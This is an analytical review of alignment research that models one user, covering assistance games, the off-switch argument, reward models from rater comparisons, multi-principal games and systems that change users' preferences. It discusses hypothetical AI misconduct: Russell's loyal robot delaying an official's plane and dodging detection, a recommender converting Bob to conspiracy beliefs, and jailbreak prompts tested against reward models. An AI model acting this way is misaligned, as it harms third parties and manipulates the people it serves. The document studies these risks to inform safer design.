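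Chalmers (2004) argues in *A Historical View of Context* that people's experience and history are part of their present context, and discusses several systems that use records of past activity to support what people are doing now. With such records, designers have less need to decide in advance which features will matter. But a longer history of the librarian's searches would not solve her problem, because it would strengthen the program's inference that she dislikes the surgeon.

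Dourish argues convincingly that no list of variables can be complete. His argument is a weaker reason to reject listing variables altogether, because he bases the incompatibility of the two traditions on philosophy and not on how well any devices worked. His own design suggestions also involve representations. One is for systems to display more of their own state. For example, laptop users who move between networks at home, at work and on the road need to know whether the connection is secure enough for what they are about to do. A program cannot easily determine what is "enough", but it can show them how the connection is set up and let them judge. He also suggests letting people change how a system works at a deeper level than its menus and shortcuts.

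These programs still contain lists, but a person decides which items matter at the moment. The diagram in the Underground control room worked in much the same way. It showed the trains' positions and very little else. The staff could use it to coordinate a response to a crisis because they all saw the same diagram and supplied the rest themselves. A short list is much more dangerous in a program that acts on its own. For example, if a program discards the articles it predicts the librarian will dislike, she may never find out that they existed.

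### Another definition of the user

Baskerville and Myers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing users*, observe that information systems researchers and practitioners have relied on the concept of the user since the field began in the 1950s, although what people do with computers has changed considerably. Lamb and Kling had wanted researchers to move to a different concept, whereas Baskerville and Myers keep the word "user" and propose to change what it means.

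On their account, users may shape how a system is used, be partners with it, be used by it, or spend much of their lives essentially inside it. The older definitions dealt badly with people who are used by a system. An employee whose browsing helps a program to rank the firm's experts may never have opened that program and may not know that it exists. She is not its user in the ordinary sense, but it can affect who asks for her help and what her managers think she knows.

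Because the definition is so wide, a designer learns less from the word "user". A designer who hears that a system has ten thousand users would still have to ask how many chose it, how many have to use it for their jobs, and how many are only in its records.

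## How alignment research came to model one person, 2016 to 2022

While some information systems researchers were trying to replace the idea of the individual user, AI researchers were developing mathematical models of one person. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that a machine could infer a person's goals from their behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well, whereas here the machine observes the behaviour and estimates the reward function. The copier at PARC had made a cruder inference of this kind when it used a closed cover to identify a step in a plan.

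In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines a robot, Robbie, watching a traveller, Harriet, accept the window seat an airline has given her. If she cared much about aisle seats, she would probably have looked at the seat map, since she was in no hurry. She didn't, so it is now more likely that she is indifferent or prefers the window. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and adjusts them after each thing she does. Pieter Abbeel, a colleague of Russell's, used this method on a harder problem, learning what expert pilots of model helicopters were aiming for in their loops and spirals, and the resulting program flew better than they did.

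*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that inverse reinforcement learning was not enough to make a machine helpful. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximising the person's reward and having it learn what that reward is. A harder problem is that the method assumes people act as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot will be making the coffee from now on has a reason to show it where the spare coffee is and what happens to a pot left on the hot plate. This takes longer than just making a cup, so a machine that expects efficient behaviour would misinterpret it.

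### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed a game in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff. Russell later called it an assistance game. The following table lists its parts and illustrates them with the employee who has to get to Lyon.

| Part | Meaning | The trip to Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Which tickets and rooms she has |
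| *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the machine | She can ask, accept or cancel; the assistant can search, suggest or pay |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the present one and both actions | The cheap fare may sell out before the assistant pays |
| Θ | The possible values of a reward parameter, θ | How many euros she would pay to avoid a change of trains |
| *R* | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 10 for the direct train at nine |
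| *P*₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | What travellers usually want |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | A late refund counts for less than a prompt one |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from *P*₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the machine know *P*₀. At each step, they both see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. Then the state changes and the next step begins.

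This definition contains all four assumptions. There is one principal, because the game has one human player and the machine's payoff is her reward alone. Her preferences are fixed, because the state changes from step to step but the reward parameters, θ, are defined as "static". Her preferences exist before the interaction, because chance draws θ together with the first state, and she knows θ before her first move.

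The assumption that behaviour reveals preferences enters through the machine's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each value of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the machine can act optimally using only the current state and this belief. To update the belief, the machine needs a rule connecting θ to the human's actions. The strictest rule is that she always takes the best action. In a common softer version, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the action's value to her and β measures how reliably she chooses well. She acts at random if β is zero, so the machine learns nothing from her, and she hardly ever makes a mistake if β is very large.

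### Paperclips and staples

The standard small example is a game about office supplies. Harriet values a paperclip at *t* dollars and a staple at 1 − *t*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine sees what she made, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It begins with no idea of *t*, so every value is equally likely. Suppose it responds to each of her moves in the obvious way:

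| Harriet makes | Worth to her | The machine makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 2*t* | 90 paperclips | 90*t* | 92*t* |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two staples | 2(1 − *t*) | 90 staples | 90(1 − *t*) | 92(1 − *t*) |

Her best move is to make two paperclips if 92*t* is more than 51, which means *t* is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Two staples are best if *t* is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those values, she should make one of each.

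If she makes two paperclips, the machine can infer that *t* lies between 0.554 and 1, with an average of 0.777. Ninety paperclips are then worth about $69.90 to her on average, compared with $50 for the mixture. If she makes one of each, the average is 0.5, and 90 of either item would be worth only $45, less than the mixture. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

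In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), Russell works through the case where *t* is 0.49. If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples, because they are worth $1.02 and one of each item is worth $1.00. With the machine watching, making two staples leads to a total of $46.92, and making one of each leads to $51.00. She therefore makes one of each, giving up two cents at first to show the machine that she likes the two items about equally.

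Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the robot ends up acting just as it would if it knew her preferences exactly, which is very nearly true. A robot that knew *t* would switch to paperclips at *t* = 5/9, or about 0.556, slightly above the equilibrium threshold. Between the two thresholds, the robot's ignorance of *t* costs her at most 11 cents.

The game also has at least one other equilibrium, though he writes that it has only one. In this other equilibrium the code is reversed, so the machine responds to two staples with 90 paperclips and to two paperclips with 90 staples. A Harriet who values paperclips at 80 cents should then make two staples, which are worth only 40 cents to her but bring her $72 worth of paperclips. Neither player gains if only one of them abandons this code. Nobody would choose it, since she gets $1.20 less than under the ordinary one, but it shows that making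 staples indicates a liking for staples only if both sides already share a way of reading the move. The copier's users and its designers had no such agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, but say that programming a person to follow an agreed policy is clearly infeasible.

They also tested teaching on a larger problem, in which the human steers a robot around a grid for half the time and the robot then continues alone from a random position. A demonstrator who ignores the robot's need to learn goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, while one who is teaching visits several good places. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after teaching on every measure. It also learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be good but not perfect, because very different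 reward functions can lead a perfect demonstrator along the same route. The demonstrator in these trials was also a program, so the results are evidence that such a robot would benefit from teaching but not that people would teach it this way.

### How far the researchers believed the assumptions

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that much of AI research "quietly assumes" that preferences are stable, stored inside people and merely revealed by their choices. They cite Suchman and Hutchins among the researchers who thought otherwise. The word "quietly" is unfair to Russell, who calls preference an "idealization" in *Human Compatible* and says he will assume for the time being that it is reasonable. He also points out that people are not born with their adult preferences. The 2016 paper suggests extending the game to a group of people with competing objectives.

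Russell also explains how the idealization could cause harm. Suppose Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. No single *t* describes her preferences, so a machine that considers only single values cannot learn them. More evidence does not necessarily correct a false assumption. If a machine is certain that *t* lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and the true value is 0.12, it will gradually become certain that the value is 0.25 and stop asking her.

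Later versions relaxed some of the assumptions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the game that also works when the human is not fully rational. Another version describes a person who is still finding out what she likes. She chooses among several actions, each with its own distribution of rewards, and learns about them by trying them, much as someone discovers which restaurants she likes. According to *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, this is probably the simplest assistance game of this kind. She learns more about her preferences as she goes, but the preferences themselves are fixed from the start.

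### One score from many raters

Companies that trained language models relied on a more practical method. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects such choices to scores. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has the score *r*(B), the probability that the rater picks A is

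*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. This is the softer choice rule from the assistance game, with two options and β set to 1. Developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

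The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers, and each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs to learn from. OpenAI trained a single reward model on all the contractors' rankings. The model's input was a request and an answer, and didn't include who had ranked the answer.

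The contractors whose rankings were used in training agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group whose rankings were not used agreed about 77 per cent of the time. These figures alone cannot show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose all the raters prefer short answers but each picks the wrong one a sixth of the time. Two of them will agree on 72 per cent of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but five-sixths of the raters always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones. Two raters picked at random will again agree 72 per cent of the time. In both cases the formula gives short answers a lead of about 1.6 points, and a language model trained on the scores will tend to give everybody short answers. That suits everyone in the first group, but one person in six in the second wants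 long answers.

OpenAI's data could not show which case was closer to the truth because, to save money, the company had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The paper acknowledges this and discusses whose preferences the model reflects, including those of the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions and the customers who supplied many of the requests. There was some evidence that pooling was reasonable, since reward models trained without one group of contractors still predicted that group's choices about 70 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than for the contractors they had learned from. But the company had selected these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers.

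Pooled comparisons also rely on evidence gathered away from the person who will receive the help. Newman (2024) makes this point about robot designers who show people an abstract situation, ask which solution they would prefer in it, and combine the answers. These answers may not match what people prefer when they are working with the robot, and they miss any change of mind that the work causes. Bannon had objected to psychologists' invented tasks on similar grounds.

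By 2025, this recipe was only part of how developers trained their models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Developers also use AI models to grade answers against written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both set priorities among instructions from the developer, the business deploying the model and the user, so they already recognise more than one principal.

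In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that training conversations normally label everything people write as coming from a single user. If three colleagues talk to an assistant together, a program has to put their names and messages into one block of text under that label. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had separate roles for different end users. They also say that training from human feedback typically reduces preferences to one number, but they cite the 2022 InstructGPT paper for this, which is weak evidence about training in 2026.

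### The case for starting with one person

The simplest defence is that alignment, properly understood, does not need most of these assumptions. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples for its user because it has concluded that she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. Its mistake belongs to the separate problem of understanding what people want. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he calls this property "intent alignment" and contrasts a system that has it with one working at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that tries to fill the future with paperclips.

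Much of what HCI researchers said about users is compatible with this definition. A system can try to do what a person wants even if her wants change while she works, depend on her job and are hard to infer from her behaviour. An aligned system would also try to help her clarify her preferences in whatever way she would like. Of the four assumptions, the definition keeps only the first, that there is one person. It can drop the other three because it leaves a great deal for someone else to solve. A program that tried to help the law firm librarian but misjudged which articles she needed would satisfy Christiano's definition without being much use to her.

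A stronger argument is that helping one person is a necessary step. A general method for serving any number of people must work when the number is one. If nobody can build a machine that reliably tries to help Harriet, there is little point in working out how a machine should divide its efforts between her and her neighbours. Nearly everybody also wants to avoid the disasters that most worried these researchers, such as losing control of a powerful machine, so it hardly matters which person's preferences the machine follows.

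Russell uses an example to show how the one-person case can contribute to control. Robbie, a robot, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. He doesn't know what the booking is worth to her, but any value between −40 and +60 is equally likely, so booking immediately is worth +10 on average. Dropping the plan is worth 0. He can also explain the plan and let her switch him off if she dislikes it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will switch him off, which is worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she will let him continue, which is worth +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth +18, the best of the three options. If he were already certain what she wanted, he would gain nothing by asking. A machine that is uncertain about its objective therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The argument needs only one person, provided she usually knows what is good for her.

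One person is also easier to model. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) call the case of one human and one machine "an appealing setting" because both have the same goal, so the machine benefits from learning and the human benefits from teaching it well. The computation is easier too. Problems in which two players cooperate with different private information are generally extremely hard to solve, but in the assistance game the only private information is the human's goal, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem for a single decision-maker, which is still hard to solve, but much less so.

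### An organisation as the one principal

Defenders can also reply that the principal does not have to be a person. The formal definition of the game calls its human player "a human or principal", and in economics the principal is often an employer. A company already has ways of settling internal disagreements, such as budgets, votes and managers who can overrule each other. If it settles them before instructing the assistant, the assistant has only one set of wishes to follow. Developers then don't have to decide how much each department's opinion should count, which they are poorly placed to do.

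A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Russell describes, gives some mathematical support for this. If an agent acting for a group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever all the members are, then, under fairly weak conditions, it must maximise a weighted sum of their individual utilities. A weighted sum is a single reward function, so the group can take Harriet's place in the game. But the theorem requires all the members to have the same beliefs about how the world will develop. For groups whose members have different beliefs, Russell's slides cite a 2018 result by Critch, Russell and Desai, in which the weights shift towards the people whose predictions turn out to be correct. An organisation whose sales and finance departments expect different things next year would therefore need a reward function that changes during the year, even if neither department changed what it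 wanted.

An assistant also gets its evidence about an organisation from individual members, who may disagree. At the law firm whose attorneys disagreed about an encrypted website, an assistant that inferred the firm's preferences from one attorney's messages would have learned only that attorney's side. Treating the organisation as the principal works well when a recognised procedure has already produced an instruction, such as a rule about travel expenses. It is less convincing when the assistant has to infer the organisation's wishes from what its members say and do, which is the kind of inference the assistance game was designed for.

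### Critch and Krueger's objection

In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger divided the subject differently, by whether one human or several are delegating a task and whether they are delegating it to one AI system or several. This gives four cases, the simplest of which is one human with one system. They discuss research on all four, but worry that the simplest will absorb effort the others need.

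This worry remains even if the one-person case is a necessary first step. Somebody then has to solve it, but that does not settle how much of the field's time it deserves or whether other work should wait. There is also a commercial reason to expect the one-person case to get plenty of attention anyway. A company that sells an assistant loses money if the assistant annoys the customer, but much less if it inconveniences people who are not paying.

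In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines Robbie, an AI loyal only to Harriet. Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner, which clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell doubts that laws could contain such a machine, because it would look for loopholes or ways to avoid detection. He concludes that a loyal AI is hard to make work unless it also considers other people's preferences. If so, progress on the one-person case alone could make matters worse for everyone but the user, since a more capable AI would be better at serving its user at other people's expense.

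The researchers who started with one person later went beyond that. Hadfield-Menell and Russell were both among Fickinger's co-authors, and Critch joined them for a second paper with the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020). But these papers came four years after the original game, and the chat formats that Yang and colleagues describe still have one place for the user in 2026.

Moving to several people also takes more than extending the same method. The one-person case is easier largely because the machine's payoff is identical to Harriet's, so she has no reason to mislead it. If the machine must also serve a neighbour who prefers staples, its payoff differs from hers, and she may do better by exaggerating how much she likes paperclips.

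## Formal models with several people or changing preferences, 2020 to 2026

### Two people and one machine

In the one-person paperclip game, the machine's only difficulty is finding out what Harriet wants. Suppose it now also serves her neighbour, and already knows what both of them want. Harriet values a paperclip at 90 cents and a staple at 10 (*t* = 0.9). Her neighbour values a paperclip at 20 cents and a staple at 80 (*t* = 0.2). The machine has the same three choices as before:

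| The machine makes | Worth to Harriet | Worth to her neighbour | Total, equal weights | Total, double weight for Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 18 | 99 | 180 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 72 | 81 | 90 |

With equal weights, the even split wins by a dollar. Paperclips win once Harriet's weight is about 3 per cent greater than her neighbour's, and staples win if his is nearly twice hers. Somebody has to supply these weights, because the machine already has all the information in the model and cannot get them by learning more about either person.

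Fickinger and colleagues call this kind of problem a multi-principal assistance game. In their version, the designer supplies a social welfare function, which combines everyone's rewards into one number. The function could add up the rewards. It could also count only the lowest reward, which favours the even split here because its lowest figure is 50. Counting only the lowest reward requires no weights, but someone still has to choose that formula over the sum.

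An office may already have settled who decides. If Harriet runs the stationery cupboard, she decides, and her neighbour's 72 dollars' worth of staples doesn't matter. Doubling her weight doesn't quite express this, because it makes her preferences count for more in every decision, including the ones that are his to make. A designer could use different weights for each decision, but would first need a list of who decides what, which the game doesn't include.

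### When exaggeration pays

The machine usually has to learn people's preferences from the people themselves, who may now have a reason to mislead it. If it gives both people equal weight, it makes paperclips when their two values of *t* add up to more than 1.11. The true values add up to 1.10, but if Harriet claims that hers is 0.92, the total passes 1.11. She then gets $81 worth of paperclips instead of $50 worth of the mixture, and her neighbour loses $32.

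Fickinger and colleagues prove that this problem is general, using a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1973. They call a method of combining people's demonstrations "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care very little about the demonstrations compared with what the machine does afterwards, a straightforward method that involves no chance must either limit the machine to two possible outcomes or let one person choose the outcome. Straightforward methods that use chance do little better, since they can only be lotteries over rules of roughly these two kinds.

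In the theorem, the second kind of method is a dictatorship, which the paper treats as unacceptable. But organisations use such methods all the time. A finance director with the final say on a budget is a dictator in this technical sense, and she has no reason to misstate her preferences to a machine that will do what she wants. Giving one person authority therefore solves part of the problem, although her subordinates may still exaggerate their needs to her.

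The researchers also tested a common method of inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid, where squares differed in three features. One person liked the second feature and liked the first almost as much. An honest demonstration served this person best when the other person cared only about the first feature. But when the other person cared only about the third, a program found a misleading demonstration that worked better. Fickinger and colleagues showed in a follow-up paper that a computer can find such demonstrations quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against them. However, the program knew the other person's demonstration and how the machine learned, and most office workers would have to guess at both.

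### Making lies expensive

One proposed remedy for people misrepresenting their preferences is to have them demonstrate those preferences by taking turns operating the machine. They get the results of what they choose, so anyone who pretends to like something has to live with it for a while.

Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the other two people have cast one vote each for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.35, so she gains by lying. This changes if she votes by operating the machine once, and the value she gets from doing so counts as much as the final outcome. Voting honestly then gives her 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93, and lying gives her 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. A voter with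 values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would still do better by lying, by 0.90 to 0.83. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, over all possible sets of values, the share of voters who could gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

The incentive disappears completely only if the demonstrations matter much more. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A dishonest demonstration loses a person at least 1 point, and changing the machine's choice gains them at most 10. No one benefits from dishonesty, then, if they care more than ten times as much about the demonstration as about the machine's choice. The first paper expresses the same requirement as a number of turns. If everyone's favourite option is worth less than 1 and exceeds their second choice by more than 0.1, more than 20 turns each are enough to make honesty the best strategy in a simple vote.

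After all those turns, the machine makes a single choice for the group. This is a serious limitation, because people usually want an assistant that watches them a few times and then acts many times. The more it acts afterwards, the more people can gain by misleading it.

Even honest people may not show the machine enough about their preferences. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but it is neither person's favourite, so the machine will never observe anyone choosing it. The researchers therefore propose that the machine carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People then have a reason to move on to their second and third choices, and the machine learns how they rank the options. It still doesn't learn how much more they value one option than another,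 so it can only guarantee a result within a certain factor of the best total value.

The follow-up paper gives a real example of manipulation. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The paper suggests that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That is probably right, but those consequences come from an employer, who also partly determines what people write at work. Penalizing people for departing from the job therefore does not necessarily reveal what they want themselves. For example, the law firm librarian's searches had serious consequences, and they revealed what the attorney needed.

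### How a reward model settles disagreements

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that people who rate a language model's answers are taking part in a vote, usually without knowing it, and work out which voting rule applies. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they received, what day it is and any mistakes they make.

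Their main result is that when there is hidden context, scores fitted to comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry formula rank the answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose an assistant can reply to a question with a bare answer, an answer with a short explanation, or a full report. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other 40 per cent rank the short explanation first, the report second and the bare answer last.

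| Reply | Against the bare answer | Against the explanation | Against the report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full report | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The bare answer beats each of the others in a direct vote, but the short explanation has the highest average. The explanation also has the highest best-fitting score, at about 1.55, compared with 1.24 for the bare answer and 0 for the report. These scores imply that 42 per cent of raters prefer the bare answer to the explanation, but 60 per cent actually do. Without the report, which is nobody's favourite, the bare answer would have the highest score.

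Raters in the majority could also get their way by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the report to the explanation, the explanation's average would fall to 40 per cent and the bare answer would come first.

The short explanation may well be the better reply in this example, since it is everyone's first or second choice. The Borda count can do more damage when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and 80 per cent of its customers are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose a richer student loses 1 point by reading about it and a poorer student gains 50. Including it then gives students an average gain of 9.2 points. If poorer students gain only 1 point, the average is a loss of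 0.6. The comparisons are identical in both cases, and the paper proves the general result that no method can distinguish such cases using comparisons alone, however many it has.

More reassuringly, the paper also proves that the scores normally rank the answers by their average value to people if hidden context affects all the answers in the same way, like random noise with the same spread for each. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than others.

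*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the Borda result and calls every such training objective a collective decision rule. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that the comparison with voting is imperfect. An election has a short list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, and the answers that people compare change as the model changes.

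### Detecting a disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the choices.

They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The reward model's training data did not show which criterion a rater had used. Differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both, so the method detected that the raters were following different instructions.

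The new model was also useful against prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers collected a set of these prompts, and an ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of them. One version of the new model did so for 13 per cent when each answer was scored by the bottom of its range, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The improvement came from this cautious use of the range, since the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32 per cent, when answers were scored by their average.

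Two departments with different needs can produce the same wide range of scores as one department with careless staff, so the range alone does not show its cause. A rater's role could be part of the hidden context, but the model would treat it as one more unknown that affects choices, like the day of the week. Judging by the bottom of the range also gives something like a veto to whoever likes an answer least. This worked well for harmful answers, where a company probably wants the people concerned with safety to have a veto. It would work badly if the lowest scores came from someone who should not be making the decision.

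### Preferences that the machine can change

The models discussed so far add people but keep each person's preferences fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models one person whose reward parameter θ changes. The next θ depends on the current θ, the state of the world and the machine's action, so the machine can influence how the person will judge its later actions.

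In their simplest example, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him one turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to normal. He rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 points when he is normal and +100 when he is a believer. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so its total is positive from the third step on. It will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start.

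Using his initial preferences instead would protect Bob, but only if he starts out as his normal self. If he is already a believer when the system starts, it will keep him a believer and convert him again if he changes his mind. The same rule fails differently for Derek, who wants above all to be a poet. The assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

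Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | The machine gains by making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | It can lock in old wishes, or push Derek into poetry |
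| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help them develop further, and Derek still suffers |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | There is often nothing the machine may do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | The machine is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
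| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Every version must find the result at least as good as inaction, so inaction may be all that is left |

Each objective either permits influence that seems wrong in at least one of the paper's examples or makes the machine too cautious to be of much use. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only inaction, because his normal self objects to any conspiracy theory. Planning only two steps ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefits of converting him take longer than that to outweigh the drawbacks. However, a short horizon encourages clickbait, which attracts attention at the expense of the user's later trust.

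These small examples were built to expose faults, so they cannot show how often real systems would have those faults. The researchers relate some existing methods to their objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles using real-time reward, and ordinary training from human feedback resembles using final reward because people judge an answer after reading it. The second comparison is loose because a rater's values hardly change while reading two answers, though the rater can still prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides something. The researchers say that all these correspondences rest on simplifications.

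It also points out that the same influence can seem welcome if we keep the numbers in Bob's example and change the story, which matters for the question of roles. A teacher and an advertiser might change a pupil's preferences by the same amount. We usually judge them differently, partly because of who they are to the pupil and whether anyone asked them to do it, but the model includes neither fact.

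The librarian is a harder case for it. When her firm switched from opposing the surgeon to hiring him, she began to judge articles about him differently. If a designer represents this as a change in θ, it looks like Bob's conversion, and an assistant following her initial preferences would keep looking for criticism of the surgeon. The designer could instead treat the firm's current case as part of the state of the world, which keeps her preferences fixed and removes the problem. This description seems better, but a designer would choose it only after learning how her job works. The model would also need a rule about who may change the case, because otherwise anyone who could edit that entry could redirect her assistant.

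### Limits on how a system may change people

Two papers released in July 2026 took up this work, one with principles and the other with a simulation. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

They review research in psychology, economics and related fields, and turn it into a mathematical outline. From the review, they conclude that preferences change over time, form partly through interaction, and have several layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to general values. The evidence that preferences form partly through interaction includes experiments in which people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A machine that asks people what they prefer may therefore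 help produce the answer.

In the outline, the state includes the person's beliefs and all the layers of their preferences. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by helping someone earn more for their family at the cost of ever seeing them.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
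- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Bob's case shows why more than one constraint is needed. Once he was a committed believer, he would endorse his conversion, so the second constraint would not protect him. The third might protect him, and the fourth would if the theories were false.

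Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not specify the thresholds or most of the measurements, so their outline is hard to test. A designer could satisfy the third constraint by choosing a generous limit, or a baseline under which people change a great deal anyway.

Organisations have only a marginal role in the outline. It separates what the system does from how it presents information and asks questions, and assigns the second to designers and institutions. The baseline can also depend on the setting, so for a teaching system it might be what a human tutor would do. This is a sensible standard, and it relies on a social role, because people have some idea of how far a tutor should influence a pupil. But the role only helps the designer choose the baseline. The equations don't represent a tutor's authority or its limits, and Kanwal and Tran leave settings with several users for later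 work.

### A thousand people with assistants

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models more people over a longer period. Its standard simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and runs for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and a similar list represents the values that would currently serve that person best, given the state of society. This second list, which the paper calls the environment, drifts slowly and in some runs jumps.

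At each step, a person's values change in four ways. They drift a little at random, and they move towards the average of the person's neighbours in a social network, towards the environment as the person learns from experience, and towards the assistant's picture of them. The paper calls the strength of this last pull alignment strength, or α, but describes the name as unusual and notes that it could be called influence. The assistant updates its picture by mixing in the person's present values at a rate λ. Because the picture is an average over the past, it always lags behind a person who is changing.

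For one person and a steadily moving environment, the distance between the person's values and the environment settles at

(α + λ) / (λ*w*) × *v*,

where *w* is how fast the person learns from experience and *v* is how fast the environment moves. At the standard settings (α and λ of 0.1, *w* of 0.05 and *v* of 0.002), this is 0.08. Without any pull from the assistant it would be 0.04, and with α at 0.5 it would be 0.24. An assistant that updates its picture faster does less harm. With α at 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 brings the distance down to about 0.05.

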